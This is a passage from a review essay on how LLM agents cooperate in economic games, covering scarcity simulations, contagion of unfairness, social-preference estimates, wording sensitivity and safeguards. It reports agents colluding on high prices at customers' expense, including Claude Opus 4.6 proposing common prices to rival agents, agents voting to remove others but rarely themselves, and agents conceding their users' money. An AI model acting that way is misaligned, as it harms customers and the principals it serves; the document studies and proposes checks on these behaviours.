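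Scarcity is another hard test of cooperation. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, changed GovSim so that each agent needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings. Eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five times each. With plenty of fish, 52.5% of groups lasted 12 rounds without losing an agent. No group did so when the lake's yield fell below what five agents needed.

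In another version, the agents could write and vote on their own laws. When fish were plentiful, this raised the figure to 75%, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Under severe scarcity, it made almost no difference. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but rarely passed such laws. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for 85% of its own proposals to remove another agent and 3% of its own proposals to remove itself.

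The agents' apparent self-interest was not a stable preference. In a separate test with a fixed law, changing one sentence in the prompt raised the agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A group's survival in a crisis could therefore depend on how its members' instructions are worded, as generosity did in the experiments with personas.

### Unfairness and imitation

Prosocial behaviour can also decline when agents copy one another, even if none are replaced. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, using a simulation called ProSim. Its agents have ages, incomes and personalities based on human data. They rate their willingness to help in six situations, such as donating and volunteering, on a scale from 1 to 7.

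The researchers tested two unfair policies on agents running on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Under one, agents that contributed equally received unequal recognition or benefits, and their ratings fell by 25% to 32%. Under the other, agents faced unequal burdens for the same task because of their incomes, and their ratings fell by 19% to 23%.

To test whether the effect would spread, Zhou and colleagues placed 104 GPT-4o agents in a network and imposed the unequal burden on a fifth of them. In each of 30 rounds, a random tenth of the network's links became active, and agents connected by those links saw each other's latest ratings before giving new ones. By the tenth round, most agents reported more unfairness. Willingness to help declined throughout the network, including among agents the policy did not affect.

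Agents that conform to their neighbours could produce this result without any sense of injustice. They would see lower ratings and lower their own, much as models in the conformity experiments sometimes followed a majority. The researchers argue that perceived unfairness explains the decline, because agents that reported more of it were less willing to help. But reporting unfairness could itself have affected the agents' later answers, as questions about feelings did in the punishment experiment. The abstract of the 2026 version, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*, no longer includes the claim about perceived unfairness.

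Helping also required no sacrifice from these agents, since they only stated their intentions. The experiment is reasonable evidence that stated attitudes can spread between copies of GPT-4o. A stronger test would have the agents give up points to help, and would compare the network with one in which no agent was treated unfairly, since the ratings might drift downwards anyway.

### Who selects real agents?

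Vallinder and Hughes argue that agents in everyday use already meet the conditions for evolution. Agents differ from one another, successful prompts and habits pass from older agents to newer ones, and users and developers favour those that do their tasks well. Whether this selection favours cooperation depends on who chooses the agents and what they count as success.

Suppose agents play the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of their users and cannot recognise defectors. If a share x of the agents they meet cooperate, a defector earns its user 1 + 2x points and a cooperator earns 2x, so a user choosing an agent only for herself should always choose the defector. A company that runs the agents on both sides of every deal gets 2 points per agent if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so it should choose cooperators. Cooperative agents could therefore do well inside a company but disappear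 from an open market.

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between developers will tend to produce selfish AI systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the process so far looks more like the domestication of animals, because people deliberately choose the traits they want. A breeder can keep a gentle dog that would not survive in the wild, and a developer can keep a cooperative agent that earns slightly less. However, the analogy is less reassuring if the people choosing the traits are competing and each wants an agent that beats other people's agents.

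Developers can also change a population much faster than births and deaths could, because one model update may alter millions of agents at once. Suppose that everyone's agent cooperates and recognises 80% of defectors, so that a few defectors could not invade. If 80% of the agents run on one model and an update makes that model defect, the share of cooperators falls to 20%. This is below the 25% they need to earn as much as defectors, so the remaining cooperators will decline too.

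Selection can also change traits that nobody intended to select. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, 20 agents differed only in their system prompts. Each agent earned money by answering arithmetic problems. If an agent went bankrupt, software replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents had no information about how the market worked or how they were doing.

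When the market fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it instead charged them for each token, they wrote about half as much and their accuracy fell to 10%. Accuracy fell even though the market didn't reward wrong answers, because the prompts that produced short answers also produced careless ones.

The experiment did not involve cooperation, but a similar side effect is plausible in cooperative settings. An agent that cooperates selectively has to use tokens to read and think about its partner's record. Users who choose the cheapest agent could end up with one that no longer checks its partner's record, which would give agents that defect an advantage.

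## Can human models predict what these agents will do?

Anyone who chooses an agent, or updates the model behind thousands of them, needs to predict how the agents will behave. Social-preference formulas can predict this only if the parameters fitted to one game also hold in other games and when someone rewords the prompt. Ideally, they would also hold for the next version of the model.

Researchers have to estimate a human model's parameters separately for each language model, rather than borrow them from human experiments. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports that four language models with no persona chose quite differently from the participants in Charness and Rabin's dictator games, even though the models had almost certainly seen Charness and Rabin's paper in training.

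### Are selfish agents easier to predict?

An agent that only maximises its own payoff seems easiest to predict, because there is no preference to measure. Anyone who knows the rules of the one-round prisoner's dilemma can predict that the agent will defect, however the game is worded and whoever built the agent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* offers some support for this. It compares 25 models on 38 games. The models scored similarly on coordination, competition and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

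But the prisoner's dilemma is unusual, because one action is better whatever the other player does. Suppose that in a stag hunt two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets nothing. A selfish player should cooperate if she thinks her partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. In snowdrift, two drivers are stuck and each would rather the other did the shovelling. Suppose two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 1. A selfish player should now cooperate if she thinks her partner is less than 50% likely to. Both games have more than one Nash equilibrium, so a forecaster who knows that a player is selfish can predict very little without also knowing what she believes her partner will do.

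Concern for others can make her easier to predict, so selfish players are not always the more predictable ones. With a λ of 1, she cooperates in this stag hunt unless she thinks her partner's chance of cooperating is below 1/6, and in snowdrift unless she thinks it is above 5/6. A forecaster who knew nothing about her beliefs would be more likely to be right predicting that she cooperates than making either prediction about a selfish player. Inequity aversion can make prediction harder in the prisoner's dilemma by adding mutual cooperation as a second equilibrium.

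### What Gemma's offers imply

Corazzini and colleagues used ultimatum games over pools of 2 to 10 units to estimate α and β for Gemma-7B, a small downloadable model from Google. They estimated α at about 0.45 and β at about 0.54, compared with the typical human values they give of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. People usually mind being behind more than being ahead, so the estimates reverse the human pattern. As a responder, Gemma accepted almost any positive offer.

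*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar behaviour in one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model gave away more than people do in the dictator game, and as a responder in the ultimatum game it accepted offers as low as $1 in all 100 runs.

Gemma's two numbers are enough to make forecasts for other games:

| Situation | Forecast with an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 |
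|---|---|
| Dictator game | Gives half, because β is above 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner has cooperated | Cooperates, which is worth 2 (defecting is worth 1.37) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner has defected | Defects, which is worth 1 (cooperating is worth −1.36) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner's choice unknown | Cooperates if at least 79% sure that the partner will |
| Four-player public goods game, each unit returns 0.4 | Contributes nothing, because β is below 0.6 |
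| The same game, each unit returns 0.5 | Contributes if the others all do, because β is above 0.5 |
| Ultimatum game, as responder | Refuses offers below 24% |

The forecast in the second row follows from the threshold of 1/3 for β in the running prisoner's dilemma. Nobody appears to have tested it on Gemma-7B. The best test would show the model its partner's move before it chooses, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, so that its choice would not depend on a guess about that move.

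The last row is wrong because Gemma did not refuse low offers. With an α of 0.454, it would refuse offers of 1 or 2 units out of 10. If it accepts 1 unit, its α can be at most 1/8.

A worse problem is that Corazzini and colleagues probably, though not certainly, calculated β directly from the average offer. They don't print their formula, but they compare their results with related work by Jillian Ross, and *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) sets β equal to 1 minus the average share that the model offers. With that formula, an average offer of 45.8% would give exactly 0.542, and Gemma offered between 46% and 48% in the versions where the players had genders.

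With this formula, a more generous proposer gets a lower β. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 offered 62% on average, which gives a β of 0.38, while GPT-4 offered 46%, which gives 0.54. The formula would be right for a different choice, in which a player either keeps the whole pool P or switches to an outcome where both players get x. Keeping everything is worth P − βP to her and switching is worth x, so she is indifferent when β equals 1 − x/P. A player who will switch even for a small x therefore has a high β. An offer in the ultimatum game is a different quantity from x, and substituting it for x reverses the scale.

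Gemma may still cooperate with cooperators, but the published β is little evidence that it will, because Gemma may have offered close to half only to avoid a refusal.

### From one game to another

Such forecasts are hard to make for people too. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same participants play the ultimatum game, the dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Inequity aversion predicted the group's average behaviour fairly well but was less accurate for individuals, whose motives in one game correlated only weakly with their motives in another. This problem may matter more for language models, because individual errors partly cancel out in a group of people, while a thousand copies of one model may all depart from the forecast in the same direction.

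The closest test on language models is very recent. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used three games lasting one to five rounds. One was a public goods game. In another, both players risked losing money if their joint contributions fell short of a target. In the third, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The partner was a program, and the prompt disclosed the rule it followed. Apart from a scale factor, the utility function was:

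U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

Here X is the model's earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental benefit or cost that the prompt listed separately from the money. The weights on money and the environment are m and v, a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings, and q is how much a gap in earnings counts against an outcome.

Abels and colleagues estimated these weights together with five parameters for imperfect choice. Without those parameters, an agent that failed to plan could look like one that didn't care. One works like γ in the logit model. The others account for an agent discounting later rounds, planning only one step ahead, repeating its last move, or picking at random.

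Abels and colleagues first tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B with no persona. In 15 separate tests of one-off choices, including dictator games and sliders like those that measure social value orientation, all three models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the three dilemmas, their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The researchers used the one-off choices to forecast the final round of each dilemma, where planning no longer matters. Every model earned more for itself in every game than the forecast implied.

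This casts doubt on the Gemma-7B forecast, which also predicts behavior in a dilemma from the division of a sum of money. Huang and colleagues' estimate of zero for Gemma 4 31B's λ also came from dilemmas, and it agrees with the weights from the games. Someone who had measured only how Gemma 4 31B divides money would have expected it to cooperate much more.

Forecasts from one game to another did better. Abels and colleagues repeated the games with 23 personas that had defined priorities, then used all the numbers fitted in one game to predict choices in the others, without refitting. They compared these forecasts with a benchmark that was given the persona's priorities and assumed the model would pursue them almost perfectly. In most cases, the forecasts were at least as accurate as the benchmark. For all three models, the best forecasts came from numbers fitted in the game with the risk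 of a joint loss.

Some of this success probably comes from the personas. If the prompt tells a model to care only about its own money in both games, its choices in one should resemble its choices in the other. But weights from another game matched a model's behaviour about as well as the intended weights, and sometimes better, so the models seem to have departed from their instructions in similar ways across games. The same instruction could also produce very different weights. Personas that cared only about the environment had an average v of 0.99 in the game with the joint loss and 0.42 in the game with the shared stock.

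Each game and each persona had only one wording, so the experiment cannot show whether the weights would survive a new one.

### Changing the words

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of wording in the dictator game, where the agent doesn't have to guess what a partner will do. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times on eight models. They then varied the system prompt, the amount, and the unit, which could be a currency, litres of water or kilograms of rice.

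Most models usually split the amount equally. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from an equal split in any variation, but Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its division a lot when the wording changed slightly. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous.

Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The long prompts that DeepSeek and xAI wrote for their own chatbots made several other companies' models more generous, although the prompts were not written for this game. An agent's behavior under a one-line system prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior in a real product.

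If an agent consistently splits equally, its choice is easy to predict, but this doesn't show that the agent has a stable preference. It may only have a habit of answering "half", which may also be why steering vectors carried over from the dictator game to other games. Such a habit wouldn't help predict what the agent does in a game with nothing to divide.

In social dilemmas, wording can matter more than payoffs. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combined four games with five settings, such as a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, snowdrift and "prisoner's delight", in which a selfish player does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

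GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in prisoner's delight, and the setting affected its choices more than the game did. GPT-4's choices depended more on the game than on the setting. In four of the five settings, it generally cooperated in the stag hunt and prisoner's delight and defected in snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma. It always cooperated between friends, often justifying this by the value of a long friendship, although the prompt described no future meetings.

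GPT-4 was therefore more predictable than equilibrium theory suggests. In the stag hunt and snowdrift, a selfish player could reasonably cooperate or defect, but GPT-4 nearly always did the same thing. Its choices fit a simple rule of choosing the action that could lead to the highest payoff in the table. Mutual cooperation pays most in the two games where GPT-4 cooperated, and defecting against a cooperator pays most in the other two. If GPT-4 was following this rule, a forecaster would have predicted its choices better with the rule, plus an exception for friends, than with any estimate of its preferences.

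*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that in public goods games, GPT-4o followed its assigned personality perfectly but was extremely sensitive to the language of the prompt. Mistral's model behaved much the same across languages, and Claude remained prosocial even under a selfish description. A correction for prompt wording would therefore have to be fitted to each model separately.

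### Changing the model

Differences between models are larger still, and they don't follow a trend that a forecaster could extend. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Over a similar period, Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4, a larger and newer OpenAI model, cooperated 48.4% of the time. Rates for the largest models are less certain because those models played only against fixed strategies and only once in each combination, but a forecast based on OpenAI's earlier decline would have been far too low.

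Similar overall cooperation rates can also hide different behaviour. In games of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Self-interest explains Gemini's pattern well but doesn't explain Claude's. It also fits Tewolde and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Flash defects in one-round games.

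In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game. Human contributions decline over the rounds, but Qwen's stayed level or rose at every size, so a human model that assumed learning would wrongly predict a decline. The models cooperated more when told that the game might continue indefinitely than when told it had a fixed end, but they did not defect in a round they were told was the last. Teo concludes that they recognise the general type of game and keep to one level of play, without revising their beliefs or reasoning back from the end.

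No single fixed λ can explain Llama-3.3-70B's behavior across two studies. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, it contributed nearly everything even when that required a λ above 4.1. In the main prisoner's dilemma of the 25-model comparison, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing, so a player with a λ above 2 should always cooperate. But across that study's cooperation games, Llama cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22.2% after its partner had defected. Both results can be right, because the prompts and partners differed and the public goods game allowed rewards.

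### Which departures can be modelled?

A departure from self-interest is easiest to model when it varies with the payoffs or with what the partner does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. Inequity aversion, Charness and Rabin's formula and simple reciprocity would all describe this reasonably well, and games with different payoffs could distinguish between them. An agent would be easier still to model if its giving fell smoothly as its gifts became less valuable, as happened with Andreoni and Miller's students.

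Errors can also be predictable if they are systematic, such as the tendency of Soffer and colleagues' models to side with their own group. Using human data to correct for such errors would not always work, because a dissenting voice moved some models in the opposite direction from people.

Random variation between runs is less of a problem for predicting totals than for predicting single choices. If an agent cooperates 70% of the time under a given prompt, nobody can say what it will do on the next run, but the logit model can describe the rate, and over a thousand runs the total will be close to 700. The total is only this predictable if the runs are independent, and they are not when agents see one another's choices.

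Sensitivity to wording is different, because running the same prompt more times does not average it out. Suppose an agent gives 80% under half of all reasonable wordings and 20% under the rest. Its average gift is 50%, but a user who deploys it with one prompt will always get either 80% or 20%. In a formula based on payoffs, the effect of writing "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" counts as noise, since the payoffs are identical. Researchers can measure the effect for a particular model, but they have no theory to predict it for the next one.

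A fuller test would fit an agent's weights in two games under many wordings, then publish a forecast for a third game under a new wording before the agent plays it. Repeating the test on the model's next version would show whether the weights still hold. Each study so far has done only part of this.

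## When does prosocial behaviour among agents do harm?

An agent's generosity may be undesirable even when it can be predicted exactly. An agent often helps one party at another's expense, for example by giving away its user's money or helping a competitor keep prices high. Agents can also do harm when they have different ideas of fairness or copy one another's mistakes.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) follows Hammond and colleagues (2025) in dividing the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they want the same outcome but fail to reach it, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. They are in conflict when they want different outcomes and fail to settle their differences. They collude when they cooperate successfully in a way that people outside the group do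 not want. Making agents care more about one another may reduce conflict, but it can also make collusion easier.

### Giving away the user's money

Prosocial behaviour can harm an agent's principal, which is the economists' term for the person the agent acts for. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent that cooperates with a defector raises the total payoff, but its principal loses a point and may not have agreed to this. The Llama model that gave away 46% of its money when it had no persona would cost a user a lot if it negotiated with the user's money.

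*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) examines what people consider appropriate when a model divides money on someone's behalf. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated the eleven ways to divide £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). About half rated divisions chosen by a person, and the rest rated divisions chosen by a language model to which the person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating in their group, so the ratings reflect what people think others find appropriate.

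Both groups rated the equal split highest, but most divisions got a lower rating when a model chose them. Ratings were about 0.2 lower for gifts of £4 or £5 and about 0.1 lower for keeping everything, with no clear difference for gifts of £8 or more. Since even the equal split was rated 0.2 lower, raters may partly disapprove of delegating the decision at all.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each offer in an ultimatum game. They rated refusing a low offer about as appropriate when it came from a model as when it came from a person, but they rated refusing an offer of 6 or more out of 10 as more appropriate when it came from a model, by 0.12 to 0.17. They also rated a model that refused offers on someone's behalf much like a person who refused them, so they did not seem to object to a model enforcing fairness.

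Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be too generous at its principal's expense. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Refusing an offer of 8 is an odd way to protect the principal, because she also loses the remaining 2. In the dictator game, where nobody could refuse, people did not rate a model's most generous gifts lower than a person's. Niszczota and Antoniou also cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people actually played the ultimatum game and were less likely to refuse high offers from an AI system than from a person.

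The participants were also judging how a model should treat other people's money. In a 2016 study that Niszczota and Antoniou cite, people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives, but did not want to own such a car. Users may similarly want other people's agents to be fair but their own to bargain hard. An agent that follows the social norm could therefore disappoint its own user.

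### Cooperating at the customers' expense

Two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating with each other, and their customers pay for it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied this in a simulated market with two similar products. If one seller charges p and the other charges r, the first sells this many units per period:

q = 100 · exp(4(2 − p)) / [exp(4(2 − p)) + exp(4(2 − r)) + 1]

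The 1 represents customers who buy from neither. Suppose the prices are in dollars and each unit costs a seller $1. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is about $1.47, while a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about $1.93. If the sellers choose only between these two prices, the formula gives these profits per period:

| | Other charges $1.93 | Other charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
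| **Charge $1.93** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.5, 36.8 |
| **Charge $1.47** | 36.8, 11.5 | 22.2, 22.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the sellers, with the customers as outsiders. When both sellers raise their prices from $1.47 to $1.93, they gain about $23 between them. The customers lose about $39 in consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid.

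The seller's concern for others can raise or lower her price, depending on whom she counts. Suppose her rival charges $1.93 and she maximises u + λW, where u is her own payoff, W is the total payoff of everyone she counts, and λ is the weight she gives that total. If W covers only the two sellers, she keeps her price high as long as λ is above about 0.16. If W also covers the customers, undercutting raises W from about 100 to 107, so she undercuts whatever λ is. A developer who taught agents to care about the other agents in a market, but not about the people, could therefore make the people worse off.

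However, self-interested sellers can also keep prices high. If the rival would respond to a price cut by charging $1.47 forever, the seller who cuts gains about $3 now but loses about $11.50 in every later period. The cut is profitable only if the chance of another period is below about 21%.

Fish and colleagues tested whether language-model agents would reach high prices without being told to cooperate. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for its next turn. They could communicate only through their prices. One version of the prompt repeated that profit was the priority, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the Nash equilibrium. With the first version, profits came close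 to what a monopolist would earn. Fish and colleagues report that the results hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

The agents' written plans suggest one reason, since some warned against starting a price war. The researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a warning of this kind, and let it choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about a twelfth of the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. Inserting a plan to undercut the rival instead lowered the price by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but the two kinds of plan moved prices in opposite directions, which suggests that their content mattered.

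The agents did retaliate, but mildly. With the prompt that led to higher prices, they followed a rival's $1 price cut with a cut of about 10 cents in the next period. If they would respond just as mildly to a large cut, they overestimated the risk of a price war, and part of the high price came from an error that happened to help the rival. The experiment doesn't settle this, because agents might react more strongly to a large cut than to the ordinary price changes in these runs. In either case, the agents were told to maximise profit, and their behaviour is not evidence of concern for their competitors.

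Agents can also divide a market instead of raising a single price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the products among themselves. If agents can talk, they may propose a deal. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes an Andon Labs test of agents in business, in which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

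High prices are harder to sustain, though, when there are more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of sellers, all running on the same DeepSeek reasoning model. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five did not reach it within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. Larger groups also made contributions to a public good harder to sustain among inequity-averse players.

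The way a company runs its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. In this market, most conventional learning programs eventually pushed prices close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period and saw the full record of their rival's prices. When they instead saw a summary of their own profits and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 periods, their prices fell towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

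When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less. The first then occasionally cut its price to win back some customers. Both prices could stay above cost even though the agents never settled on a common price. A regulator who looked only for matching prices would miss this.

### Do models favour other models?

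Agents could also harm outsiders by preferring to deal with other AI systems. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between a product described by a person and one described by a language model, and did the same with academic papers. The models mostly preferred the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those descriptions might have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, and counted a preference as bias only where the models showed it more often than people did.

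A preference for model-written text could hurt people who write their own advertisements or applications. But the models were choosing between texts, so they may favour a certain style of writing regardless of who produced it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference among models for their own text in the same data.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found a different bias, in favour of AI as a field. When they changed only a job's title to one related to AI, models predicted a salary about 10% higher. This could mislead someone choosing a career, but no other model benefits from it.

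Neither kind of evidence shows that a model would give something up to help another model. A dictator game could test this directly by varying only whether the recipient is a person or an AI agent. The test is worthwhile because the "Group Blue" label's effect on conformity suggests that even an arbitrary shared identity can influence some models.

### Fair agents that cannot agree

Agents that all want to be fair can still disagree about what fairness requires. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate the problem with two players who must choose the same concert, Bach or Stravinsky, to get anything at all:

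| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the first player thinks it fair to choose the highest total, so she chooses Bach, where the total is 5 instead of 4. The second thinks it fair to do the best for whoever gets least, so he chooses Stravinsky, where the lower payoff is 2 instead of 1. Both standards are impartial, but the players get nothing if they stick to them. They could instead toss a coin, which would give them 3 and 1.5 points on average and is the best option by a third standard of fairness, the highest product of the two payoffs (4.5 instead of 4).

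Selfish players might also clash at first, since she gets more from Bach and he gets more from Stravinsky. But once one of them sees that the other will not move, that player does better by agreeing, because refusing yields nothing. An inequity-averse player may still refuse. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, Bach is worth 1 − 3α to the second player, so he would rather get nothing if his α is above 1/3. A player with a positive λ would accept either concert, because agreement also raises the total. The danger therefore comes more from disliking inequality or insisting on a principle than from concern for others in general.

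Stastny and colleagues tested this with small agents trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. They trained some agents to cooperate by one standard of fairness and to punish a partner that seemed to defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually did well together. In the bargaining games, the agents did slightly worse with partners that had the same standard and much worse with partners that had a different one.

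In one of these games, an agent can mistake fairness for cheating. Two agents move around a grid and must work together to collect some of the coins, which are worth more to one agent than to the other. An agent that wants equal payoffs will think it fair for the one that gains less to take an extra coin alone now and then. An agent that wants the highest total payoff may treat this as defection and punish it, as some did in the experiment.

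The punished agent may think it has done nothing wrong and retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that the first punishment removes 4 points and each agent then responds in proportion to what it has just lost. If each takes half as much as it lost, the losses are 4, 2, 1 and so on, and never add up to more than 8. If each takes exactly as much, the feud never ends. If each takes one and a half times as much, the losses are 4, 6, 9 and 13.5, which total 32.5 points after four punishments. The models that punished unfairness far more often than people did, and with little regard to its size, would be poor at limiting such a feud.

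To avoid such disputes, Stastny and colleagues built agents that each had a list of more than one acceptable standard. If a partner's behaviour fitted a different standard on the agent's list, the agent chose again from the list instead of punishing the partner. Agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

However, a flexible agent can do worse than a stubborn one. If the second player accepts either concert and the first accepts only Bach, the second always gets 1 point. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the others are flexible, just as each driver in the snowdrift game wants the other to shovel. If all developers do this, their agents get nothing.

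Language models may also have this problem, even though most of them favour equal splits, because an equal split can mean equal coins or equal points. In Piche and colleagues' game, 10 coins can be worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, so giving each player five coins gives one 50 points and the other 5. Yadav and colleagues' selfless agents reached fewer deals than greedy ones, which suggests that well-meant instructions can also get in the way of an agreement.

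### Conventions and copied mistakes

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how a choice spreads through a group. At each step, software paired two agents at random from a population of 24, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, but the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter within about 15 rounds, each made up of many pairings, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

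The groups favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M with no history, they picked each about half the time. They began to prefer M only after failing to match their partners. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this led most populations to settle on M. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

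Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter from the established one, to see how many it took to change the convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letters. The 2% was one agent in a population of 48 Llama 3 agents. They cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25%.

An attacker could use this to change a group's habits, but the experiment does not show that false beliefs would spread as easily. The letters in the experiment were equally good, and an agent earned more points by adopting the common one. But an agent may have evidence against a false answer, and the models in the conformity experiments usually kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong.

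Copying can still do harm when agents are unsure, because it can make a group less accurate while making it look more reliable. Suppose seven agents each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If six of them copy the first, the group is always unanimous but right only 60% of the time. Someone who assumed the seven answers were independent would think they were 94% likely to be right.

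### Which safeguards fit which harm?

These problems have different causes, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another:

| Harm | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving away the user's money | State whose payoff counts and limit what the agent may concede | The agent may miss deals that need generosity first |
| High prices | Restrict what agents see of rivals' prices, monitor prices, fine collusion | High prices can have innocent causes |
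| Clashing standards of fairness | Agree on a standard beforehand, or accept several, and limit retaliation | Stubborn partners exploit flexible agents |
| Spreading mistakes | Collect answers before agents see each other's, and test whole groups | Copies of one model may make the same mistake anyway |

A merchant cannot rule out collusion by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Telling a pricing agent to serve only its user would not help either, because the agents were already doing that when they kept prices high.

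Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that developers should therefore govern groups of agents through monitoring, explicit rules, rewards and penalties, rather than rely on training each agent to behave well. A penalty has to be large enough to remove the gain from the behaviour it punishes. In the market above, sellers each earn about $11.50 more per period when they all charge $1.93 than when they all charge $1.47. If a regulator detects one such period in ten, the fine for each detected period has to exceed about $115. Even then, the fine will deter only agents that take the risk of being fined into account.

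Some safeguards also conflict. Records of past behaviour helped agents cooperate in the experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Vallinder and Hughes, but a seller can use the same kind of record to detect a rival's price cut and retaliate. Hiding rivals' prices may therefore protect customers, but hiding every agent's record would also protect defectors. A marketplace could instead show agents whether a seller delivers what it promised, without giving competitors a live feed of its prices.
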